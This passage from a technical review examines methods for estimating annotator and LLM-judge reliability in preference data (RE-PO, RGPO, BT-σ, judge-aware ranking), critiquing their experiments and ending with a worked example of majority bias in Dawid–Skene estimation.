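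The theorem therefore covers the easy half of the problem, in which somebody has already supplied the correct reward. In practice the reward comes from the same labels, and a wrong reward leads to a wrong reliability. The annotator in the example picks the better answer 73% of the time, and each of these combinations predicts exactly that rate:

| Gap according to the model | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
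| Estimated reliability | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

Fitting plain DPO to this annotator's labels would give a gap near 1, and the reliability update would then put the annotator's error rate near zero. A dataset with both easy and hard pairs provides more information about the right combination of gap and reliability, but the theorem doesn't show that RE-PO finds it.

The requirement that some probabilities differ from 0.5 also matters early in training. When a gap is zero, $w_i$ equals $\eta_k$, so the average weight equals the current estimate. Each annotator's estimate therefore stays at its starting value until the model has learned some preferences.

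### The largest gains involve only one annotator

The main experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on answers to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A language-model judge then compared the models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2 with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Mistral-7B gained the most on this measure, rising from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5% with RE-PO. Llama-3-8B rose from 40.8% to 44.1%.

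These datasets don't record who made each comparison, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of one virtual annotator. That may be correct for the Llama-3-8B dataset, whose labels apparently came from a single automatic reward model, ArmoRM, after which the dataset is named. The experiment shows that discounting labels that contradict the model can help even when every label has the same $\eta$. It can't show any benefit from telling annotators apart, because all labels were assigned to one annotator.

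Cao and colleagues justify treating a mixed pool as a single annotator on the grounds that the pool has an equivalent average reliability. If half the labels come from someone with reliability 0.95 and half from someone with 0.65, a model without annotator identities should use 0.80. That is correct, but averaging loses information about the individual annotators. For a label that contradicts a gap of 2, the pooled reliability gives a weight of 0.35. If the developer knew who made the label, the weight would be 0.72 for the better annotator and 0.20 for the worse one.

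RE-PO can also be wrapped around other training losses. Cao and colleagues tried three, called IPO, SimPO and CPO, and report gains for all of them. The biggest was for IPO on Llama-3-8B, where the ordinary win rate rose from 41.6% to 48.6%. But RE-PO needs a probability that the chosen answer is better, and IPO doesn't supply one, because it trains with a squared error. RE-PO therefore takes the difference between the loss for the observed label and the loss for its reverse, and passes it through the logistic function. Let $h$ be the expression in square brackets in the DPO formula and $\tau$ IPO's own setting. The squares cancel:

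$$\sigma\!\left[\left(h+\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2-\left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right] = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2h}{\tau}\right).$$

This has the same form as DPO. The "robust" version of IPO therefore replaces the squared error with a logistic loss and also adds a reliability, so either change could have produced the gain. The same construction alters the SimPO and CPO losses. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses that aren't likelihoods. Of the four comparisons, only the one with DPO isolates the effect of the posterior weights.

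#### Sensitivity to the settings

Even with DPO, the size of the gain depends heavily on two settings. The results below are for Mistral-7B. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user queries, and a language model judges the answers here too.

| Starting reliability | α | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 28.5 | 28.6 | 12.4 |
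| 0.55 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 30.1 | 27.2 | 13.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 12.8 |

The main experiments used a starting reliability of 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the combination that scored best on the length-controlled measure. At the seven other settings, the gain on that measure ranged from 1.6 to 4.9 points, with a median of 2.6. Changing only the starting reliability removed the gain on Arena-Hard, and the two smallest values of $\alpha$ left the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate below plain DPO's. With 805 instructions, a win rate of about 30% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so some of the variation in the table is probably noise. A developer who can't tune on the final benchmark should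 expect a gain closer to 2.6 points than to 7.

Label smoothing, a simpler remedy, assumes that every label has the same fixed chance of being wrong, say 10%. RE-PO and label smoothing are identical at the first training step, because every gap is zero and every posterior weight equals the starting reliability. Any advantage of RE-PO over label smoothing must therefore come from later changes in the weights.

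There is some evidence that the weights can identify bad labels. One prompt asked for only a number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. Both answers began with the correct number, 13. The rejected answer added a short explanation, while the chosen one added invented problems and solved some of them wrongly. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037. With a reliability of 0.9, that weight means the chosen answer has a 0.4% probability of being better under the model. Cao and colleagues selected such cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often a low weight is justified.

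### 227 real annotators

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons labeled by 227 people, some of them experts in the subject of the prompt. Its 41,844 labels average four per comparison and about 184 per person. Because the dataset records who made each label, RE-PO can estimate each annotator's reliability separately.

Training on MultiPref with RE-PO instead of DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.3% to 40.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 30.2% to 32.9% for Mistral-7B, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge. The ordinary win rates rose by 4.2 and 3.2 points.

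The annotators' identities may have contributed nothing to these length-controlled gains of 4.1 and 2.7 points on MultiPref. RE-PO also gained 3.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 7.0 for Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback prompts, where it used a single reliability for all labels. The ablations vary only the starting reliability and $\alpha$, so they don't isolate the effect of annotator identity. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with every label assigned to one virtual annotator, or with the annotators' names shuffled among the labels, would test this directly. If the gains stayed the same, identities would have contributed nothing.

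Most of the estimated reliabilities are close to 1, but a tail of annotators score much lower. The tail persists whether everyone starts at 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so RE-PO isn't merely returning its starting value. But the main peak moves closer to 1 as the starting value rises, which shouldn't happen under the theorem's conditions. Many of the gaps probably stayed small during training, which leaves the average weight close to the current estimate. The tail is therefore better evidence of who disagrees with the model than the exact estimates are of anyone's accuracy.

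#### The test with synthetic noise

To check the estimates against known error rates, Cao and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and flipped some of the labels in UltraFeedback. They defined an annotator's true reliability as the rate of agreement with GPT-4o's labels. In one experiment, they made a single annotator's labels steadily noisier. In another, one annotator kept the original labels while a second had a copy of them with more and more flipped. In both experiments, the estimates closely tracked the rates of agreement with GPT-4o. In the two-annotator experiment, the estimate stayed level for the annotator with the original labels and fell for the other.

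This is better evidence of joint estimation than the theorem, because the model had to learn the preferences from the noisy labels. But the conditions were favourable, since the flips were random, as RE-PO assumes, and the noisy annotator judged the same pairs as the clean one. The test measured how accurate the estimated reliabilities were, not whether knowing them produced a better language model.

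RE-PO probably benefited from the fact that, in the main experiments, the model saw each comparison only once. A large network can memorise its labels, which would make every label seem correct and push every reliability towards 1. With a single pass, RE-PO computed each label's weight before the model had trained on that label, so the weight was close to a test on unseen data. Training for many passes would weaken this protection.

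### Estimating the annotators before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) proposed finishing the reliability estimates before training begins. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), applies Dawid–Skene to the votes on each pair, without using the text of the answers. The three categories are that the first answer is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. Each annotator gets a three-by-three confusion matrix, which can represent someone who calls a tie whenever the choice is difficult. After EM converges, RGPO assigns each pair its most probable category and drops the ties.

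The estimates also determine how strongly each remaining pair affects training. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix. For each pair, RGPO ignores votes for a tie and adds up the scores on each side. If three annotators with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 prefer the first answer and one with 0.5 prefers the second, the first answer has $2.0/2.5 = 0.8$ of the total. The disagreement is the entropy of this split, $H$, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. RGPO then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

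$$\tfrac12\big(\tanh(1-H)+1\big).$$

This gives 0.64 in the example, 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an even split, so an evenly split pair still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one. The score is also cruder than the confusion matrix. An annotator who guesses among the three categories scores about 0.33 and still adds weight to their side, although Dawid–Skene would ignore their votes.

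On MultiPref, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3% with RGPO, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest improvement came with SimPO on Qwen2.5-7B, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

Huang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, where training with SimPO lowered Llama-3-8B's ordinary win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO the rate was 25.6%, still below the untrained model's, although the length-controlled rate rose from 30.3% to 40.3%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in. "Annotator 3" is therefore whoever's rating is listed third, and may be a different person for each pair. The six positions received scores between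 0.48 and 0.70. These differences may reflect how the data were compiled, but they don't measure any individual's skill.

#### Did the identities matter?

Huang and colleagues removed each half of RGPO in turn, using Llama-3-8B on MultiPref:

| Method | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| RGPO without the EM estimates | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without the consistency weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
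| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the EM estimates. However, these also change which pairs the model trains on. With equal votes, 12% of pairs count as ties and drop out. With EM, 29% do, leaving 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. The model might have improved because RGPO removed close calls, whoever had voted on them. (The reported 19% saving in training time also matches the reduction in the number of pairs.)

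As a control, Huang and colleagues removed the votes that annotators had marked as unsure or as random guesses, then trained with DPO. This gave 36.1% on the length-controlled measure, well below RGPO. But it removed only 4% of the votes, so the two filters differ greatly in how much data they remove. A fairer control would run the same EM algorithm with one confusion matrix shared by all annotators, which could still find ties but wouldn't distinguish between annotators. The paper doesn't test this variant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of annotator identity either.

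The annotators' identities affect at least some of RGPO's labels. In one example, two annotators preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other. Equal votes would have produced a tie, but RGPO labeled one list the winner, which requires treating the annotators differently. It is unknown how many pairs change in this way, or how often the new label is better.

The evidence for the consistency weights is weaker. Huang and colleagues tried dividing $1-H$ by different constants before applying the tanh function. Dividing by 2.5 gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.4%, and dividing by 3 gave 39.1%. Yet the weights barely changed, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 with the first constant and from 0.50 to 0.66 with the second. The 2.7-point difference is therefore probably due to chance, and it is as large as RGPO's gain over DPO. Huang and colleagues mark that gain as statistically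 significant, but they list only one random seed, and a significance test on one run of each method can't account for variation between training runs.

RGPO needs several people to judge the same pair, their errors to be independent and the majority to be reliable, but mistakes by the language model can't distort its reliability estimates. The scores account only partly for difficulty, so an annotator who gets many ambiguous pairs may still be penalised, contrary to what Huang and colleagues say. The tie category absorbs some ambiguous pairs, but Dawid–Skene assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on all pairs within a category.

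That assumption may help explain why the two methods score MultiPref's 227 annotators so differently. RE-PO rates most of them as close to perfect, while RGPO's scores average 0.65. RE-PO attributes many disagreements to small reward gaps, while RGPO counts them as errors and also scores annotators on recognising ties. Neither method's scores can therefore be read as accuracy rates independently of its model.

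### Users who prefer the stronger model

Cai and Li consider labels from ordinary users rather than paid annotators. Chat services sometimes show a user two answers to their own question and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted, but many may click carelessly, and the service can't insert test questions because users write the prompts. Dawid–Skene can't be used either, because it relies on comparing different people's labels for the same item, and only one user judges each pair.

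Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which fully attentive users prefer the stronger model. A careless user prefers it half the time. In general, user $k$ picks it with probability

$$P_k = \tfrac12 + (2\eta_k-1)\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $2\eta_k-1$ is what Cai and Li call attentiveness, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full attention. This is Crowd-BT's formula averaged over prompts. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.9 and a user picks the stronger model in 40 of 50 comparisons. Their attentiveness is $(0.8-0.5)/(0.9-0.5) = 0.75$, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.875. The calculation never looks at the prompts or answers.

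If $\mu$ is unknown, clicks alone can't separate it from attentiveness. Users who pick the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or have an attentiveness of only 0.2 with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li suggest measuring $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons, or restricting it with prior knowledge, for example that the stronger model wins at most 70% of the time.

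With $\mu$ known, an EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness is distributed among users and then computes each user's probable attentiveness. Cai and Li prove that the estimated distribution converges to the true one as the numbers of users and labels grow, provided that the true distribution belongs to the assumed family. Unlike RE-PO's theorem, this result doesn't require a correct reward model, because the method doesn't use one. However, every user's prompts must come from the same mix. If the stronger model is much better at code but only slightly better at poetry, attentive users who mostly ask for poetry will look careless.

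#### Simulated users

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. Users followed an existing reward model's scores when attentive and chose at random when careless. Cai and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on the labels of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The win rates are against the model before training, and the last column shows results from filtering by the users' true attentiveness.

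| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model writes both answers, every user picks each side half the time, so the filter can't tell attentive users from inattentive ones. A larger difference between the models makes attentiveness easier to estimate. For a user with an attentiveness of 0.75, 50 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.10 when $\mu = 0.98$ and 0.27 when $\mu = 0.74$. But the language model learns less from comparisons with a very weak model, so Cai and Li recommend a moderate difference. The table only partly supports this, because they report a better average reward at $\mu = 0.74$ but the same filtered win rate, 64%, at both values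 of $\mu$.

These results are the clearest sign in the three papers that knowing who made each label can help, because the filter removes whole users based on their records. They are also the most artificial, since careless users chose at random, with no consistent bias, and the same reward model supplied both the attentive choices and the average reward scores in the evaluation. Filtering might help less in a real service, where weak judges still know something and discarding their labels loses information.

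The EM algorithm may also be unnecessary for this use. When every user has made 50 comparisons and $\mu$ is above 0.5, ranking users by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they picked the stronger model. An error in $\mu$ doesn't change that order. The algorithm becomes useful when users have different numbers of labels or when a developer wants to choose a cutoff. Keeping 80% of users worked best when most were attentive, and a stricter filter was better when more of them were careless.

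Knowing which model is stronger provides outside information about where the answers came from. Like an anchor, this fixes the direction without requiring a reliable majority of users. However, the filter then favors users whose choices agree with that information. A user who always picks the longer answer will seem fully attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers. With $\mu = 0.74$, such a user could pick the stronger model every time, more often than a perfect judge would, and the method would still rank them at the top.

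## Language models as the annotators: estimating the quality of judges

Cai and Li could check their attentiveness estimates only on simulated users, because nobody knows how carefully a real user clicks. The check is easier when the annotators are language models, which are usually called judges in this role. A judge doesn't get tired and costs little to run, so a developer can have every judge compare every pair. The developer can estimate rewards and sensitivities from those comparisons alone, then use human scores to check the ranking and the estimates of each judge's quality.

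Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, ran this test with eight small open-weight models. Their two main datasets have human ratings on four aspects, such as coherence. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. Every judge compared every pair on each aspect in both orders, giving 96,000 answers per judge for SummEval.

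### Probabilities in place of picks

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Qian and colleagues recorded the probabilities each judge gave to the answers "A" and "B", not just which one it would pick. Judges tend to favour one position, so the probabilities are averaged over both orders of the two summaries. If a judge gives a summary 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the corrected probability is 0.75. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, the corrected probability is 0.5.

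Their method, BT-σ, fits the sensitivity model to these probabilities. Each judge has a "discriminator" that divides the reward gap, so the sensitivity $\beta_k$ is one divided by the discriminator. The fit maximises

$$\sum_k\sum_{(A,B)}\Big[p_k\log\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)+(1-p_k)\log\sigma(-\beta_k\Delta)\Big],$$

where $p_k$ is judge $k$'s corrected probability that A is better. A general-purpose optimiser adjusts all the rewards and sensitivities together from random starting values, without human labels. Each summary gets its own reward, while a judge keeps one sensitivity across all articles.

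When every judge has compared every pair, the resulting ranking has a simple form. At the best fit, the slope with respect to each reward $r_i$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_k\beta_k\sum_{j\neq i}p_k(i \text{ over } j)=\sum_k\beta_k\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(\beta_k(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

If all sensitivities are positive, the right-hand side is larger for items with higher rewards. BT-σ therefore ranks summaries by their average win probability, weighting each judge by its sensitivity. Suppose three judges have sensitivities of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. They give summary A average win probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and give summary B 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The weighted totals are 1.7 for A and 1.6 for B, so A ranks higher, although B would with equal weights.

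With probabilities as input, sensitivity measures confidence as well as accuracy, so a hesitant judge that is never wrong can get the same sensitivity as a confident judge that sometimes is. On pairs with a gap of 2, a judge that always gives the better summary a probability of 0.74 has a best-fitting sensitivity of $\log(0.74/0.26)/2$, or 0.52. A judge that gives 0.9 to the better summary on 80% of pairs and 0.9 to the worse one on the rest has the same sensitivity, because the probability it gives the better summary also averages 0.74.

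### What weighting the judges gained

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four aspects. A value of 100 would mean the same order as the human scores, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two orders.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of win probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry on picks | 47.3 | 57.3 |
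| Crowd-BT on picks | 48.4 | – |
| Sensitivity model on picks | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry on probabilities | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| The same, calibrated with human labels | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.9 |

Plain Bradley–Terry probably outperformed the plain average because Qian and colleagues corrected for order before every Bradley–Terry fit but apparently not before taking the plain average. They attribute the gain to Bradley–Terry's consistent overall ranking. That can't be the reason, because with complete comparisons and equal sensitivities, the formula above shows that Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking as the plain average, so the two methods should tie.

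Weighting the judges then adds 1.1 points on SummEval and 1.4 on Topical-Chat. Qian and colleagues tested significance only against the plain average, so these smaller gains might be due to chance. On a third dataset, NovelEval, BT-σ scored 46.9 and plain Bradley–Terry 45.3. These scores cover only 7 of the 21 questions, because Qian and colleagues dropped those where the judges' rankings had almost no correlation with the human scores.

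BT-σ outperforms Crowd-BT because of its input. On SummEval, where both were run, Crowd-BT and the sensitivity model scored almost the same when both used picks. As in Jin and colleagues' simulations, the choice between modeling reliability and modeling sensitivity hardly affected the ranking.

BT-σ, which uses no human labels, did slightly better on average than calibrating the judges with them, although calibration was ahead on three of the eight aspects. The calibration method was temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks a judge's probabilities so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. This moves a weak judge's probabilities towards 0.5, which reduces its influence on the average across judges. Qian and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each judge and aspect, using the same human labels that they later used for evaluation.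 Temperature scaling doesn't directly optimize the ranking, so a method that used the labels for that purpose might do better than both.

Using only the best judge, had it been known, would sometimes have worked better than weighting all eight. On Topical-Chat, plain Bradley–Terry on Gemma-2-9B's picks alone scored 63.7, higher than any method that combined all the judges. On SummEval it scored 50.4, against 50.5 for BT-σ with all eight. Which judges were included also mattered more than how many there were. On Topical-Chat, BT-σ scored 55.1 with seven judges and 58.9 with a different selection of three.

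### Estimated and measured quality

Qian and colleagues compared each judge's estimated sensitivity with its measured quality, which they defined as the rank correlation between that judge's own average win probabilities and the human scores. The Pearson correlation between sensitivity and quality was 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat. The rank correlations were 0.86 and 0.60, and on single aspects they ranged from 0.40 to 0.81. Comparisons alone therefore ranked the judges roughly correctly.

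With eight judges, however, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from 0.04 to 0.95. One judge, Llama-3.2-3B, was far worse than the rest, and a single outlier like this can produce much of a correlation. Its measured quality on SummEval was 17.8, compared with 46.8 for Gemma-2-9B. The measure of quality also depends on the order correction. Llama-3.1-8B ranks fifth by its plain average and second by its Bradley–Terry fit to corrected probabilities.

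Sensitivity was more closely related to consistency. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a cycle in its preferences, which no set of rewards can explain. The correlation between sensitivity and freedom from cycles was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat.

Position bias probably explains part of this. If every pair of six replies has one winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. Yet the average reported for one Topical-Chat aspect is 0.44, so the count must have used the uncorrected probabilities, where a judge can prefer whichever reply comes first. This creates extra cycles, and the order correction then pulls the same judge's probabilities towards 0.5 and lowers its sensitivity. A consistent judge can also be a poor one, since a judge that always prefers the longer reply has no cycles.

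### Ranking whole language models

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, $\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)$, to rank language models. Here, a model's reward describes how good its answers are across many prompts. Judges pick an answer or declare a tie, which counts as half a win for each model.

To fix the shift and the scale, Xu and colleagues require

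$$\sum_i r_i=0,\qquad \sum_k\log\beta_k=0.$$

The second condition makes the geometric mean of the sensitivities 1, as it is for 4, 1 and 0.25.

This rule works badly when a judge guesses. If one of 18 judges has a sensitivity of one millionth, the other 17 need a geometric mean of 2.25 to compensate, and every reward shrinks by the same factor. The rewards shrink toward zero as the guesser's estimated sensitivity does. Xu and colleagues had to exclude the judge GLM-4.5-Air from one analysis because its near-zero sensitivity made the confidence intervals unstable, and the normalisation probably contributed. Dividing by the largest sensitivity, as TriTrust does, avoids this problem.

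Xu and colleagues' identifiability theorem assumes that at least two models differ in reward and that every judge has a positive chance of comparing every pair. Under these assumptions, the comparisons determine the rewards and sensitivities except for shift, scale and sign. Hosseini and colleagues' theorem leaves the same three undetermined but requires less overlap between judges' comparisons. Xu and colleagues fix the sign by requiring every sensitivity to be positive, so their method, like Aczel and colleagues', can ignore a judge whose preferences are reversed but can't learn from its labels.

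#### Confidence intervals

Xu and colleagues also prove that with enough comparisons, the errors in the estimated rewards and sensitivities follow a normal distribution. The usual 95% interval for a reward, a sensitivity or the difference between two rewards is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Plain Bradley–Terry can give misleading intervals when judges differ in sensitivity. Suppose half the labels come from a judge with sensitivity 2 and half from one with sensitivity 0.5. At a gap of 1, the better model wins 75% of the time, so plain Bradley–Terry would estimate the gap as 1.1. At a gap of 3, it wins 91% of the time, and the estimate would be 2.3. The second gap is three times the first, but its estimate is only about twice as large. More labels narrow the interval around the wrong value. In simulations, the sensitivity model's 95% intervals contained the true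 rewards about 95% of the time, while plain Bradley–Terry's contained them less often as the data grew.

On real data, Xu and colleagues report that modelling the judges' sensitivities narrowed the intervals by 5.4% on Chatbot Arena and 13.5% on their own 45-model dataset. They interpret this as greater precision, but the fits with and without sensitivities use different units. On Chatbot Arena, the best and worst models are 1.31 apart with sensitivities and 1.93 apart without. Relative to the distance between the best and worst models, including sensitivities makes the intervals about 40% wider on Chatbot Arena and about 6% wider on the 45-model dataset. The wider intervals may be more accurate, but they aren't evidence of greater precision.

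#### Agreement with people and between datasets

The best evidence for the ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, where Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using language-model judges and compared the result with a ranking based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 when they included judge sensitivities and 0.9699 when they did not. The first ranking differs from the human one by the equivalent of three swaps between neighbouring models. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues present as a correction, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and each model's interval extended about 0.21 either way.

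Another test used six judges considered weak and two considered strong. Estimating sensitivities raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference was the sensitivity model's own fit to all the data, so the increase shows only that the method gives similar rankings with fewer judges. It doesn't show that either ranking is right. The two strong judges received the highest sensitivities, 3.5 and 2.9, but one of the supposedly weak judges received 2.8.

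Sensitivity also depends on the task. Most judges' estimated sensitivity was similar on MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, but Llama-4-Scout's was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.80 on UltraFeedback, and Mixtral-8x7B's was 0.79 and 0.12. In the 45-model dataset, some judges were more sensitive on long questions and others on short ones. Allowing for this moved no model by more than one place in the ranking, probably because it averages over many questions.

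### Judges who disagree systematically

A judge may have low sensitivity because it sees quality poorly, or because it sees well but values something different. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a second term to distinguish these cases:

$$\log\frac{P_k(A \text{ over } B)}{P_k(B \text{ over } A)}=\beta_k(r_A-r_B)+u_k\cdot(v_A-v_B).$$

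Here $r$ is a consensus reward. The vector $v$ gives each item's position on one or more dimensions along which judges disagree, and $u_k$ gives judge $k$'s leaning on each dimension.

To keep the terms separate, Yu and colleagues require that, across judges, the sensitivities average 1 and the leanings average 0, and that $v$ be uncorrelated with the consensus reward. The consensus is then the average of the judges' individual scores, and $\beta_k$ measures how strongly judge $k$'s scores follow it. Further conditions fix the scale and direction of the lines of disagreement.

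Yu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The judges' scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each of two general judges | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus (average) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

All three judges have a sensitivity of exactly 1, so a model with only sensitivities can't represent their disagreement. Subtracting the consensus from the expert's scores leaves 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the other answers. The general judges' remainders are half as large and have the opposite sign. The method reveals the disagreement about A, but it can't determine which judges are right, and its consensus still ranks the buggy answer first. Anyone who read sensitivity as capability would conclude that the expert was no better than the other judges.

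The extra term helps predict real judges' choices. Yu and colleagues held back some comparisons and measured how often each model predicted them correctly:

| Dataset | Plain Bradley–Terry | Sensitivities only | With systematic disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues' 45 models | 61% | 61% | 62% |

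Sensitivities alone improved prediction by at most one point. On the three public datasets, differences in what judges prefer evidently mattered more than differences in how sharply they follow a shared ranking. These figures measure how well the model predicts judges and don't show how well its consensus matches human preferences.

The gain is also indirect evidence that judges don't err independently. Judges depart from the consensus in patterns, which Yu and colleagues use to group judges that behave alike. Gemma's results also suggest that errors are not independent, because if they were, the eight judges' errors should largely cancel and a well-weighted jury should clearly beat its best member. Neither result measures how often two judges are wrong about the same pair. Xu and colleagues assume that errors are independent given the rewards and sensitivities, and leave correlated errors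 to future work.

Modelling disagreement doesn't protect the consensus from a dominant bias. In one test, Yu and colleagues added a source that favoured a fixed group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the original judges combined. The rank correlation between the new consensus and the original one was 0.62 on UltraFeedback, 0.23 on MT-Bench, 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and −0.33 on the 45-model dataset. The statistical model with only sensitivities did worse on the first three and about equally badly on the last.

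### From juries to crowds and reward models

Human annotators provide far less evidence about their sensitivity than language models do. If the rewards were known and differed by 1 in every pair, the standard error of a sensitivity near 1 would be about 0.01 with the 48,000 pairs that each judge compared on SummEval, 0.17 with 184 labels (the average per person in MultiPref), and 0.71 with ten labels. In practice the rewards are also uncertain, people give one pick instead of a probability, and their attention varies from day to day.

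Xu and colleagues found that when the total number of comparisons was small, adding judges could make the ranking worse, because each judge contributed fewer labels. They also kept the total fixed while restricting which pairs of models the judges compared. With just enough pairs to connect all 45 models, the rank correlation with the full-data ranking was 0.61. With twice as many pairs, it rose to 0.82. Comparing only a few of the possible pairs can therefore work in this setting, but each model still had many answers that judges could compare.

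Yu and colleagues' main identification result requires even more overlap, since each judge's own comparisons must connect all the items. Human annotators who work on different prompts can't meet that condition. Yu and colleagues also give conditions for judges with incomplete comparisons, but advise avoiding this case where possible because those conditions are hard to verify.

A reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. Like Crowd-BT, these three methods fit a separate score to each item and don't use the text of the answers, so accurate estimates of the judges' sensitivities don't guarantee accurate rewards for new answers.

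A reward model also has to score individual answers correctly, which is harder than ranking language models. Even plain Bradley–Terry reached a rank correlation of 0.97 with human rankings of the models on Chatbot Arena, where errors on single answers could average out. When ranking summaries of the same article, BT-σ reached only 0.50, even though every judge had compared every pair.

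## When agreement is a poor guide to skill

In Yu and colleagues' coding example, two general judges outvoted the expert although all three were equally sensitive. Most methods so far assume that annotators judge by one shared reward and make errors independently. When either assumption fails, agreement with other people is no longer good evidence of skill. A model with one number per annotator also assumes that someone good at one kind of question is equally good at the rest.

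### Four annotators who prefer longer answers

Five annotators compare 100 pairs of answers. The longer answer is factually correct in 60 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40. Four annotators always pick the longer answer, so they are right 60% of the time. The fifth checks the facts and always picks the correct answer.

Let Dawid–Skene EM start everyone at a reliability of 0.7. On the 60 pairs where all five agree, the E-step gives the longer answer a probability of being better of

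$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5} = 0.986.$$

On the 40 disputed pairs, the checker's vote cancels one of the other four, which leaves three:

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3} = 0.927.$$

The M-step then averages these probabilities over each annotator's labels:

$$\eta_{\text{others}} = 0.6\times0.986+0.4\times0.927 = 0.96, \qquad \eta_{\text{checker}} = 0.6\times0.986+0.4\times0.073 = 0.62.$$

In the next round, each of the four has a weight of 3.2 in log-odds and the checker has 0.5. The estimated probability that the longer answer is better is now close to 1 for every disputed pair, and the estimated reliabilities settle at 1.00 for the four and 0.60 for the checker. The true accuracies are the reverse, 0.60 for the four and 1.00 for the checker.

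A much better starting point only delays this. Here EM starts with the checker at 0.99 and the others at 0.60, which is almost exactly right:

| Round | Probability that the longer answer is better (disputed pairs) | Checker's reliability | Others' reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
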